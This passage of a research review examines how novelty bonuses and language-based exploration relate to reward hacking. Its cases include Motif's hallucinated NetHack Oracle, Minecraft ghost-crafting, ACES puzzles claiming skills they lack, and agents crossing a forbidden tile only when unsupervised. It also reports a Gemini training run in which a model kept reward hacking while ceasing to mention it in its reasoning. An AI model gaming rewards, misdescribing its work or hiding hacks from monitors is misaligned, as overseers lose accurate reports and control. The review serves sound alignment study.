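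The researchers had also changed the game to let agents eat items they carried, which the standard version mostly prevents. This may not have mattered, because the mold's corpse lies on the floor, but the change makes it a little harder to say why earlier methods had never found the exploit.

### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call what happened misalignment by composition, meaning that an agent can behave acceptably when it optimises either of two rewards alone but unacceptably when it optimises their sum. They suspect the same thing could happen in other systems, such as chatbots.

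The name fits only half of the evidence. Motif's bonus led to sensible play by itself, but the task reward alone led to no successes, so there was no behaviour to call aligned. Combining the two gave the agent the skills to reach a flaw that was already in the success checker. Any agent that could survive long enough to eat a yellow mold and then wait would have had the same incentive, however it had learned to survive.

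The term is still useful as a warning about testing. If a designer had trained a separate agent on each reward, one would have played well and the other would have failed. The designer would have had no reason to expect a third kind of behaviour from an agent trained on the sum of the rewards.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without intending to change its meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and told the model to choose the message more likely to show improvement. With the resulting ratings, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. On the score task, the two prompts gave about the same results.

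Their explanation is that the wording changed some of the language model's choices, which changed the ratings and, in turn, where the agent went. They don't say which ratings were responsible. Perhaps a slightly higher rating for stairs or a slightly lower one for corpses was enough for the agent to learn one solution before it came across the other. If so, a designer couldn't have predicted the outcome from either prompt.

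The same method produced the intended behaviour when given a prompt that most readers would consider equivalent, so it is hard to treat the exploit as typical of language-guided agents. Two prompts are too few to estimate how often each result would occur.

### Ghost-crafting in Minecraft

The second case uses human knowledge but no captions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a simulated mouse and keyboard. The agent first learned to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for each item needed along the way.

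Imitation guided the agent's exploration. Most reinforcement learning agents explore by trying random actions. This one received a penalty for departing from the behaviour it had learned from videos of people, so when it had found no better action, it did what a person might do. An agent trained without the videos received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from two versions of the imitator. The broad version was trained on all the videos. The early-game version was trained further on videos with descriptions such as "let's play episode 1", which mostly show people starting out in a new world. The broad version reached an average reward of about 13, while the early-game version reached 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its games.

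According to Dharna and colleagues, the broad version exploited a glitch that they call ghost-crafting. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The player can't use it, but the reward function counts it. The broad version collected the reward for crafting tables this way, which left it without the working table it needed to make tools. The early-game version didn't learn to do this. The original researchers hypothesize that it had a stronger tendency to make the first few items properly, because the players in its videos do so repeatedly.

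A ghost table earns 1 point, the same as a real one. The full set of items up to an iron pickaxe is worth 24 points, and about 20 of them depend on a working table. So ghost-crafting is a trap only for an agent that hasn't yet learned what a real table leads to. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned this will drop the glitch even after rediscovering it. The Oracle exploit is different because it gives the whole task reward, so an agent has no reason to move on from it.

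The two accounts of the broad version don't match well. Dharna and colleagues report that it failed to learn even what it needed for a simple pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that it learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, which requires a stone pickaxe and therefore a real table, but that it then failed to smelt iron, probably because the imitator was so unlikely to try it. Both accounts could be partly right if the agent made real tables but ghost furnaces, which would earn the reward for a furnace but smelt nothing, though neither group reports this.

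The early-game version avoided the exploit that the broad version found. It had seen everything the broad version had, and then more of what was relevant, so it would be misleading to credit a narrower human prior. The comparison suggests that human knowledge protects against an exploit when it makes the intended route easy to find. Baker and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

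A caption bonus might well have made this glitch worse, because a captioner that reads the inventory would report a new crafting table whether or not it was real.

### Whether human knowledge exposes more exploits

Dharna and colleagues rely on both cases to argue that human knowledge makes agents better at searching, and so at finding exploits. They think knowledge from language models tends to "supercharge" the old failures. For Motif, they attribute the idea to the original researchers, who speculated that the bonus had exposed the agent to rarer game mechanics.

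In the Motif experiments, a more knowledgeable judge also appears to have made the exploit more common. Agents guided by the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded on the Oracle task much more consistently than those guided by the versions with 13 and 7 billion, and the agent guided by the largest model succeeded mostly by hallucinating. The evidence would be stronger if Klissarov and colleagues had also reported how the agents guided by the smaller models succeeded.

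The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because Dharna and colleagues chose its 26 cases for being surprising. They would not have included a language-guided agent that explored a flawed environment and found no exploit. The collection also contains many exploits by agents with no knowledge from language. In one, agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. The agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of trying to win. Exploits like these need no special skill in exploration, because the agent comes across them in ordinary play.

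Another case supports the opposite view, at least for one kind of exploit. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* received a bonus for screens unlike those it had already seen. It left its starting room and then settled in front of some animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. This was an instance of the noisy-TV problem, with the agent exploiting the bonus rather than the task reward. The developer fixed it by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that perceived only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape and colour, wouldn't have got stuck there. They add that such an agent might instead find an endless supply of new descriptions somewhere else.

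The NetHack and Minecraft cases show that human knowledge doesn't reliably keep agents away from exploits. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and Motif's is well documented. Neither experiment included equally capable agents without language, so the cases don't show that language-guided agents find more exploits than such agents would. The agents that missed the Oracle exploit never found the Oracle, so they had no chance to exploit it and aren't a useful comparison with Motif.

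A matched comparison would need an agent that survives as long and fights as well as Motif's but gets its bonus from something other than language. If that agent also learned to hallucinate the Oracle, competence would explain the exploit. If it usually went down the stairs instead, something about the language bonus would be leading agents to the mold.

Both cases provide little evidence about exploits that captions leave out, the kind that language-defined novelty is supposed to suppress, because killing a monster, eating a corpse and obtaining a table are all easy to describe. Nobody would know if Motif's agents had missed another flaw in NetHack because no message led towards it.

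### Later agents on the same task

Later NetHack work could have shown whether the exploit was a fluke. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that needs no screens saved in advance. While the agent plays, a language model labels the messages the agent sees as helpful or unhelpful. The agent earns a bonus for the helpful ones, again divided by N³. In a run of two billion steps, the model labelled about 810,000 messages.

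Zheng and colleagues kept the Oracle task in its original form. They acknowledge that earlier work had found a way to hack it, but say they include it for completeness because it is still hard. The agents trained on task reward alone failed completely, while all the versions of ONI and a new run of Motif did much better. But the paper reports a single success rate for each method and doesn't separate real successes from hallucinated ones, so the results don't show whether the agents used the exploit. The agents also had a ready-made command for eating, which may have made the exploit easier to find by chance.

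A rerun of Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 bears on the idea that the language model's knowledge exposes exploits. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters did about equally well on the Oracle task. The advantage of a larger model may therefore have been specific to Llama 2, or a small model may now know enough about NetHack.

The other finding concerns a much cruder bonus, a simplified version of Du and colleagues' ELLM. It looks up a list of numbers for each word in a message, adds the lists together, and compares the total with that of a sentence describing the goal. No language model judges the message. The bonus can't handle the word "not" properly. When Zheng and colleagues gave it one goal that asked for gold but no fighting and another that asked for fighting but no gold, the agents behaved almost identically. It still matched or came close to Motif and ONI on the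 four main tasks, including the Oracle, when they divided it by the message count. Without the division, agents trained with it never succeeded on any of the three tasks with rare rewards.

Klissarov and colleagues' corrected version of the task, which rejects hallucinated successes, could show whether those agents were also hallucinating or were finding the real Oracle. If they were hallucinating, finding the exploit takes no understanding of NetHack, only a bonus that favours messages with words like "kill" in them. If they were finding the real Oracle while the agents with a language model hallucinated, that would be the best evidence so far that the language model's knowledge leads agents to exploits.

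## New descriptions without new behaviour: gaming the words

The *Pokémon Red* agent that stopped to watch water and flowers was earning its novelty bonus exactly as its developer, Whidden, had defined it. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Whidden explains that the program kept shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step, if no copy matched the current screen within a set threshold, the agent earned a reward and the program added the new screen to the collection.

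Where the agent got stuck, the water, the flowers and some passers-by all moved at once. Suppose the water cycles through 8 images and the flowers through 4, and one passer-by can stand on any of 30 tiles, facing any of 4 directions. The agent can then see 8 × 4 × 30 × 4 = 3,840 different screens without moving.

Whidden's remedy, a higher threshold, also hides small changes that matter, such as a new line of dialogue in a familiar text box. Captions seem to avoid this trade-off. Every frame of the animation could get the same caption, "a boy beside a pond with flowers", and its bonus would soon fade. New dialogue would still produce a new caption if the captioner reads text.

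Dharna and colleagues trace the trap to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game, and an agent that sees raw pixels. Captions change only the last of these and so, in their words, may "merely shift the noisy TV effect to a higher level of representation". Whether this happens depends largely on how the captioner selects words.

### One state, many sentences

The count formula assumes that the same state always gets the same caption. This assumption holds for a game's built-in messages and for most captioning programs, but a vision-language model usually generates captions with some randomness. Even with the randomness switched off, a small visual change, such as a ripple in the water, might change the caption.

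A hypothetical captioner might describe a state as "a boy stands beside a pond". If it has four words for the boy, three for standing, four for beside and three for the pond, and can mention either the boy or the pond first, it can produce 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 captions for that one state. If it can also add one of ten details that aren't there, such as a fishing rod, or add nothing, the number rises to 3,168.

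The table shows the bonus an agent would earn by standing still for 10,000 steps if each exact caption earns 1/√N and every wording is equally likely.

| Captions for the one state | Total bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 100 | about 1,860 |
| 288 | about 3,000 |
| 3,168 | about 7,100 |
| A new sentence every time | 10,000 |

If each wording comes up many times, K wordings multiply the total bonus by roughly √K. The total in the second row matches what the agent earned in the corridor example for visiting a hundred tiles a hundred times each, when every tile had its own count. So a hundred wordings for one state would cancel the whole reduction in bonus that the tiles' shared caption produced.

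How much this distorts exploration depends on whether the captioner has more wordings for some states than for others. If every state had 288 wordings, the agent would earn a larger bonus everywhere and have little reason to prefer one place. But a cluttered or blurry scene can probably be described in more ways than a blank wall, so the bonus would draw the agent towards whatever the captioner describes least consistently. This is the noisy-TV problem, except that the randomness is in the captioner and not in the room. The agent could also learn to cause the variation, for example by turning the camera slightly if each new angle changes the sentence.

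The main experiments of 2022 couldn't reveal this problem. The games or hand-written programs supplied the captions, and Mu and colleagues had also edited the MiniHack messages to reduce their variety.

### Exact matches and embeddings

The obvious remedy for synonyms is to compare embeddings, so that sentences with similar meanings count as nearly the same. This helps with some kinds of variation more than others. The examples below are invented, and the last column gives the likely result, though it would vary with the embedding model.

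| First caption | Second caption | Has the state changed? | Bonus with exact matching | Bonus with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a boy beside a pond" | "a child near some water" | No | Full | Small |
| "a boy beside a pond" | "a boy beside a pond, watching a dragon" (there is no dragon) | No | Full | Probably large |
| "the alarm is on" | "the alarm is not on" | Yes | Full | Possibly small |

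Embeddings handle synonyms well, but an invented dragon changes a caption's meaning about as much as a real one. The last row shows the opposite error. The word-by-word embedding that Zheng and colleagues tested in NetHack couldn't handle "not" properly, and if the bonus doesn't reflect that word, the agent has little reason to switch the alarm off.

A designer can set a minimum distance below which two captions count as identical, as Tam and colleagues did. This brings back Whidden's trade-off, because a minimum high enough to filter out every paraphrase may also filter out a one-word change that matters.

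### When the agent controls what the captioner sees

A captioner can use consistent wording and still describe something that didn't happen, because the agent influences what is in the picture. Dharna and colleagues retell a robotics experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips and chose the one where the robot came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

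A captioner would quite possibly have made the same mistake as the people, since Celemin and colleagues found that vision-language models also judge depth poorly. A caption bonus would reward the agent for the caption "the claw is holding the ball" whether or not it was true.

One false event does limited damage if its bonus fades with repetition. The damage would be more serious if the agent could fake many different events, or if the bonus renewed every episode, as in ELLM. The agent could then earn high bonuses without learning to grasp anything.

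### Puzzles that claimed skills they didn't need

The clearest case of new descriptions without new content comes from a system that writes programming puzzles. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, introduce ACES, which tries to fill an archive with Python puzzles that are both varied and difficult. It defines variety in words, using a list of 20 skills such as recursion and hashing. The same language model, Llama 3 70B, does all the writing, solving and labelling:

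1. ACES picks a target at random from about 21,700 possible combinations of skills.
2. It finds the three closest combinations that already have puzzles and takes one puzzle from each as an example.
3. It asks the language model to write new puzzles that require the target skills.
4. The model tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves, and scores the rest by how rarely it succeeds.
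5. The model labels the puzzle with the skills it needs, and ACES files the puzzle under that combination.

An empty combination is a set of skill labels that no puzzle has received yet. In early experiments, the model wrote each puzzle and its description in response to the same request. It often wrote a simple, generic puzzle and listed the requested skills in the description, although solving the puzzle didn't require them. The labelling step treated the description as accurate, so ACES filed the puzzle under a rare combination. According to Dharna and colleagues, most of the archive's categories filled up this way, and the system appeared to be producing a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

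The false descriptions then spread. A puzzle alone in a rare category is chosen as an example every time ACES draws on that category, whereas a puzzle in a crowded category is only one of many candidates. Pourcel and colleagues found that ACES used the mislabelled puzzles as examples too often and copied their misleading descriptions into later puzzles.

Nobody trained the model to do this. Its weights never changed, and it received no reward for filling the archive. The problem arose because the same step received the request and wrote the evidence of having met it, and the archive kept whatever looked rare. A count-based bonus also favours rare captions, so an agent that could write its own captions could exploit the bonus similarly, and training would reinforce the behaviour.

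The researchers fixed this by having the model describe each puzzle in a separate step, with no mention of the target skills. Dharna and colleagues say the labelling step then saw only the code. According to the original paper, it also received the new description, which the request for a particular skill could no longer influence.

Labels can be wrong even when nothing is gaming them. Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 puzzles themselves and compared their labels with the model's. By their standard, 29% of the model's labels were wrong, and it missed a quarter of the labels it should have given. Most puzzles had two or three labels. If the errors were independent, all of a puzzle's labels would be right only 50% of the time with two labels and 36% of the time with three. Each error can make an ordinary puzzle look like a new combination of labels, so some of the 700 or so combinations that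 ACES filled were probably labelling mistakes.

Pourcel and colleagues recognised this problem and checked the archive with measures that ACES hadn't used. They embedded every puzzle and calculated the average distance between the embeddings. ACES's puzzles were more varied than those of the competing methods by this measure too, and a second embedding model gave the same result.

One of the competing methods tried to spread its puzzles out in the first model's embedding space. It did better there than the same kind of search using skill labels, but its advantage didn't carry over to the second embedding model or to the labels. In this experiment, variety measured in words was more general than variety measured in embeddings. Language can measure novelty better than the alternatives, but it may still need safeguards against gaming by whoever writes the descriptions.

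### Training that changed the wording more than the behaviour

A training run at Google shows what can happen when training puts pressure on a description. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If training also acts directly on that reasoning, a model that games its tasks may stop gaming them, or it may continue and only stop writing about it.

The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

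| What Google measured | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown, though anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought it was more than half solved. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. The model would then have been using far fewer of the telltale words even when it still mentioned the hack.

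In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run.

The run shows that pressure on a description can change the description while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. It doesn't show that agents with a caption bonus will learn to game their captions, because it didn't involve exploration or a novelty bonus. The model also wrote its own text, whereas most agents with a caption bonus have a separate captioner. In this run the model left things out, but a bonus for new descriptions would be more likely to encourage false claims, like those in ACES.

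Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Captions raise the same concern if the designer also uses them as a record of what the agent did. Once the agent is rewarded for new captions, a log full of them is weaker evidence that it has done anything new. Pourcel and colleagues' embedding check was informative because the search had never used those embeddings to choose puzzles.

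### Exploits of the bonus and exploits of the task reward

In NetHack and Minecraft, agents collected task reward in ways the designers didn't intend. The *Pokémon* agent instead exploited its novelty bonus, collecting it without finding anything worthwhile. These two kinds of exploit need different remedies, and fixing one may not fix the other.

Exploits of the bonus are usually easier to notice when there is also a task to complete, because the agent keeps collecting the bonus without making progress and somebody investigates. An exploit of the task reward looks like success. Dharna and colleagues describe teams of agents trained to fight battles in StarCraft II, with no extra rewards for intermediate steps. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the rewards rose and the researchers thought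 training was going to plan. A caption such as "the enemy team is defeated" would have been true whether the agents or the built-in AI controlled the units.

This difference disappears when the goal is novelty itself. ACES's early archive looked like a success because the researchers wanted variety and the labels indicated it.

The difficulty score in ACES could also be gamed through the puzzles themselves. Pourcel and colleagues point out that a puzzle could accept an answer at random one time in 50. The model would solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 64% of the time, and the puzzle would then usually score close to the maximum for difficulty. They didn't see this happen. The score is harder to game than one based on a description, because it depends on running code.

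A language model's judgement can also be a flawed task measure. Rainbow Teaming is a system that searches for varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. It also fooled the model that scored the responses, so its archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares responses, which was harder to fool.

| Case | Where the flaw is | Would removing the novelty measure fix it? |
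|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon* agent watching flowers | Bonus for new screens | Yes |
| Captioner that varies its wording (invented) | Bonus for new captions | Yes |
| ACES puzzles with false descriptions | Labels that define variety | Yes, but ACES would lose its way of seeking variety |
| Rainbow Teaming's fooled scoring model | Score for success | No |
| Motif's agent hallucinating the Oracle | Check for task success | No, though the agent might no longer reach the flaw |
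| StarCraft agents leaving the battle | Boundary of the simulated battle | No |

A designer can therefore handle the first two cases by reducing the weight β to zero late in training. An agent that has been watching flowers then has no reason to stay, though it may have spent most of its training there and learned little else.

Repairing the bonus can also expose flaws in the task reward. An agent stuck by the pond can't find an exploit in the next town. Once the designer makes the captions consistent, or raises the threshold as Whidden did, the agent reaches more of the game and can find any exploits there.

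## Language models that explore by describing their own options

In most of the systems described so far, one program acts and another describes what happens. When the agent is a language model, it does both: it reads the task, writes some reasoning, and then writes an action, such as a piece of code or a tap at certain screen coordinates. An option that its reasoning never mentions may go untried, even without a captioner.

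Much of this work trains the model with GRPO. The model attempts each task several times, often 8 or 16, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. Exploring therefore means making the attempts different enough that at least one succeeds. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

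### Writing the strategy before the action

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, argue that ordinary randomness mostly produces differences that don't matter. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. An agent operating a phone then taps slightly different points on the same button. Strategy-Guided Exploration, or SGE, applies the extra randomness to a plan instead:

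1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in plain language.
2. It samples the strategy at a high temperature (1.2 in most of the experiments) and everything after it at a lower one (usually 0.7).
3. It makes 6 to 16 parallel attempts at each task, so one task gets a range of strategies.
4. About a quarter of the time, the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier in training and asks for a better or different one. Sometimes it includes a successful strategy as inspiration.
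5. The model earns reward only for completing the task, and GRPO updates it as usual.

SGE uses no novelty bonus, but like captions, it relies on language to group equivalent actions. In one phone task, the agent has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a drop-down menu. A small model kept trying to type the extension into the file name instead. When Szot and colleagues sampled 16 actions in the ordinary way, the taps clustered on the extension in the file name. With SGE, the taps spread over the dialogue box, and one hit the menu.

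The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks that the models completed in a single attempt.

| Environment | Untrained model | GRPO | GRPO with SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Operating a phone | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Tidying a simulated house | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Calling tools in simulated apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The plain GRPO models also wrote a strategy first, so the gain comes from varying the strategies and reflecting on old ones. SGE also solved problems that the untrained model seemed unable to solve. On the programming problems used for training, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. With one attempt per problem, SGE solved 73% and the best competing method solved 64%. SGE needed a capable model, though, and barely helped one with 600 million parameters.

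New strategies could be new only in their wording, like the ACES puzzles labelled with skills they didn't require. Szot and colleagues checked for this by counting outcomes, treating two programs as different only if they failed different tests. SGE's programs produced more distinct outcomes over training than plain GRPO's. The check was worth making because the two texts that the paper presents as different strategies both describe a binary search combined with a sliding window.

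SGE makes an action more likely if a strategy leads to it. If the right strategy has a 2% chance of coming up in each attempt, sixteen attempts include it at least once 28% of the time. If more varied sampling raises the chance to 10%, that figure rises to 81%. SGE doesn't help an odd action that no strategy would suggest, but it doesn't suppress it either, because it samples actions at the same low temperature that the ordinary agents use throughout. As with a caption bonus, the agent neglects unnamed options because named ones get more of its attempts.

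SGE could favour exploits that have a name. It stores a strategy as successful if the attempt earned the reward, so a strategy that passed the tests without solving the task would go into later prompts as an example. Szot and colleagues don't report looking for this.

### Five strategies, and solutions outside them

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, fixed the list of strategies before training started. They worked on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To build the list, they grouped a model's own solutions by its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. They then merged groups whose solutions used the same method, which left seven candidate strategies.

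A candidate strategy qualified only if both worked examples and a short written instruction reliably led the model to use it. Five qualified: working step by step, setting up equations, applying a known formula, reasoning backwards from the answer, and changing one condition to see what depends on it.

The model tends to stick to one strategy on each problem, so further attempts mostly repeat the same mistake. The training method, PSRA, makes two attempts with each of the five instructions and two with none. It then makes more attempts, an average of ten per problem, where a mixture of right and wrong answers seems likely, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. When an instruction leads to a correct solution, PSRA also trains the model to produce that solution without the instruction.

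Cui and colleagues tested the trained models on new problems that the untrained model had failed all 16 times. PSRA's model solved 26% of them and plain GRPO's solved 17%. Using five generic strategies, such as planning and analogy, instead of ones from the model's own solutions brought the figure to only 19%. PSRA's average gain over GRPO on the main mathematics tests was smaller, from 34.6% to 36.9% for the largest model.

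The model can still produce solutions outside the five strategies, because PSRA always includes some attempts without an instruction, and training can reinforce any that are correct. But no instruction prompts the model to use an unlisted approach, and PSRA's estimate of the approaches missed on a problem includes only those that one of the five instructions can elicit. The two rejected candidates are almost literally unnamed, since they are patterns in the model's own work that the researchers couldn't reliably get it to produce on request.

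According to Cui and colleagues, the five strategies account for most of the approaches that a limited number of attempts would miss. But they predict the missed approaches with a network that learned from the untrained model's own solutions, so a method the model never uses can't be counted as missed.

During ordinary GRPO training, some instructions to use a particular strategy gradually lost their effect before the model had started using that strategy by itself. PSRA adds a training term to prevent this. Without that term, a system could keep requesting five different strategies and get much the same solution each time.

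### Novelty without a description

A bonus based on names can reward differences that have little to do with success. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the untrained model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81. Another version was trained with an added small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraph titles that was new in the current training batch. Compared with the untrained model, this version gained four questions and lost three.

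Differences of a few questions could be chance, but Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason for the weak result. The trained model's searches were mostly ones that the untrained model might have written, while its reasoning about the results was less familiar. The bonus rewarded looking up something different, when much of the improvement lay in using what the search returned. (Another of their tests gave the searches some credit too.)

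Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty in the hidden states instead. They average the model's hidden states over a whole response, which gives a list of numbers h, and compute

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the responses used for comparison

Σ records how well those responses cover each direction in the space of hidden states, and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few of those responses share. If all responses with the same caption had the same h, of length 1 and at right angles to every other caption's, the bonus would depend only on a count, and would equal 1/(λ + N) after N responses with a given caption.

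Tuyls and colleagues first used this measure, without any training, to decide which of a large pool of answers to check. In one test, the pool was a set of computer-generated protein sequences, and the hidden states came from a protein model. They had to check an average of 240.3 sequences to find one that software rated as plausible when they chose at random, but only 6.7 when they chose by novelty. Few people could describe the difference between two such sequences in words, so captions would help little here.

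On a set of competition problems, a model trained using GRPO with the bonus solved as many in 80 attempts as a plain GRPO model did in 256. With many attempts, the plain GRPO model also did worse than the untrained model, and the bonus largely prevented this.

Hidden states also reflect worthless differences. The selection method stopped helping when Tuyls and colleagues generated the answers at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text also looks novel. This is the noisy-television problem, with the model itself producing the noise. The weakest models gained nothing from the method or got worse. Szot and colleagues tried a related bonus, random network distillation on hidden states, for their programming agent, and it did worse than plain GRPO. They point out that many differences between programs are only syntactic.

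A cheaper measure is how surprising the model finds its own response. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, define

bonus = −(average log-probability of the tokens in the response)

where a token is a word or part of a word. This is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and if it gave every token 0.5, the bonus is 0.69. Paid in full, it could reward strange but bad answers, so the researchers cap it:

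total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward| / κ, α × bonus)

Here α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward, and the weight ω falls during training. With this bonus, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 48.2 to 50.6. When ω stayed constant, the score didn't improve.

Perplexity measures how confident the model was, which a description of its solution leaves out. Two correct solutions might both be summarised as "solves by substitution", but the one with less expected steps gets a larger reward. Among wrong answers, the most confident get the largest penalty. The weakness is that unusual wording also raises perplexity, so the model can increase its reward by wording a familiar solution oddly.

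Dai and colleagues also tested a measure that does not depend on names or wording. They trained several networks to predict the reward from a partly written solution and gave a bonus where the predictions disagreed. With 16 predictors, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 under a different training method, PPO.

They had first tried to count responses by their text embeddings, sorting similar ones into the same cell. Most responses ended up in the same few cells or in neighbouring ones, and they concluded that a single embedding can't distinguish different lines of reasoning. Tuyls and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too general, since their measure also reduces each response to one list of numbers. Neither group tested agents that move through an environment, so it is unclear whether such a bonus would help such an agent find a gap in a wall.

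### Stopping at the first good answer

A language model can also explore too little when every option has a name. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution in three kinds of task. Each contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early:

- **HillSearch:** The model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. One narrow peak is at least four times as high as the other seven.
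- **TreeSearch:** The model explores a branching tree one node at a time. Some branches start with high rewards that soon level off, and others start low but keep improving.
- **MaxSatSearch:** The model sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four switches.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a short program for each task. In HillSearch, for example, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. The table shows average scores with 48 queries, and the best possible score is 1.

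| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, best of four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

In the failed runs that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B searched around the first peak it found, followed a poor branch to its end, or changed only a few switches at a time. In MaxSatSearch, a random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the important condition, so 48 random settings would have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once.

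Splitting the queries into separate runs shouldn't help a good explorer, because a single run could include the same queries. It usually helped these models, which suggests that their earlier results were limiting their search. Replacing the full history with periodic summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B. In HillSearch, each summary listed the intervals the model hadn't yet searched, and six summaries raised its score from 0.33 to 0.62. A description that names unexplored options can therefore widen a search.

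The researchers designed these traps to catch an explorer that commits early, and they knew the tasks when they wrote the programs. The models are also more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning. But more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three tasks with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

Training can narrow the search further. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers trained language models to propose research ideas. Late in training, two easy-to-implement ideas made up 119 of 128 samples. Penalizing similar ideas brought no clear gain early on, and the researchers stopped that run.

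### When the obvious route is the exploit

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* uses text grid worlds to show how early commitment can affect an agent when the reward is flawed. The agent sees a grid of symbols and a list of actions, but is not told the goal. It receives a reward, while the researchers keep a separate, hidden score that measures what they actually want.

In a world called Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent is penalised for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the violation either way. In Boat Race, the agent should go round a track, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

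The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in these worlds. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both measures. After training in Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model earned a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, and the smaller models did worse. In Boat Race, the two largest models earned a reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth, but their hidden score was near zero.

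The paper blames the models' initial competence, which took them straight to the nearest reward. The researchers tried several remedies:

- Giving credit to individual steps made no difference.
- Letting the model see its last 10 steps instead of 2 made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness in the model's output changed nothing, and a larger one made the output incoherent.
- A prompt to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move led to more exploration at first. Then the model found the shortcut and settled on it as before.

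This is evidence against the hope that an agent with human-like expectations will stay away from exploits. It is less relevant to the narrower argument that captions suppress exploits nobody would describe, because most explorers would try a short path and a nearby arrow first. The study also included no agent trained without language in the same worlds, so it can't show that competence made the exploiting worse.

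Better exploration would help more in Boat Race than in Absent Supervisor. The paper estimates that an agent could get a reward of about 50 in Boat Race, so stepping back and forth isn't the best way to collect reward. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut gives more reward when nobody is watching, so an agent that found the safe path would have a reason to use it only under supervision.

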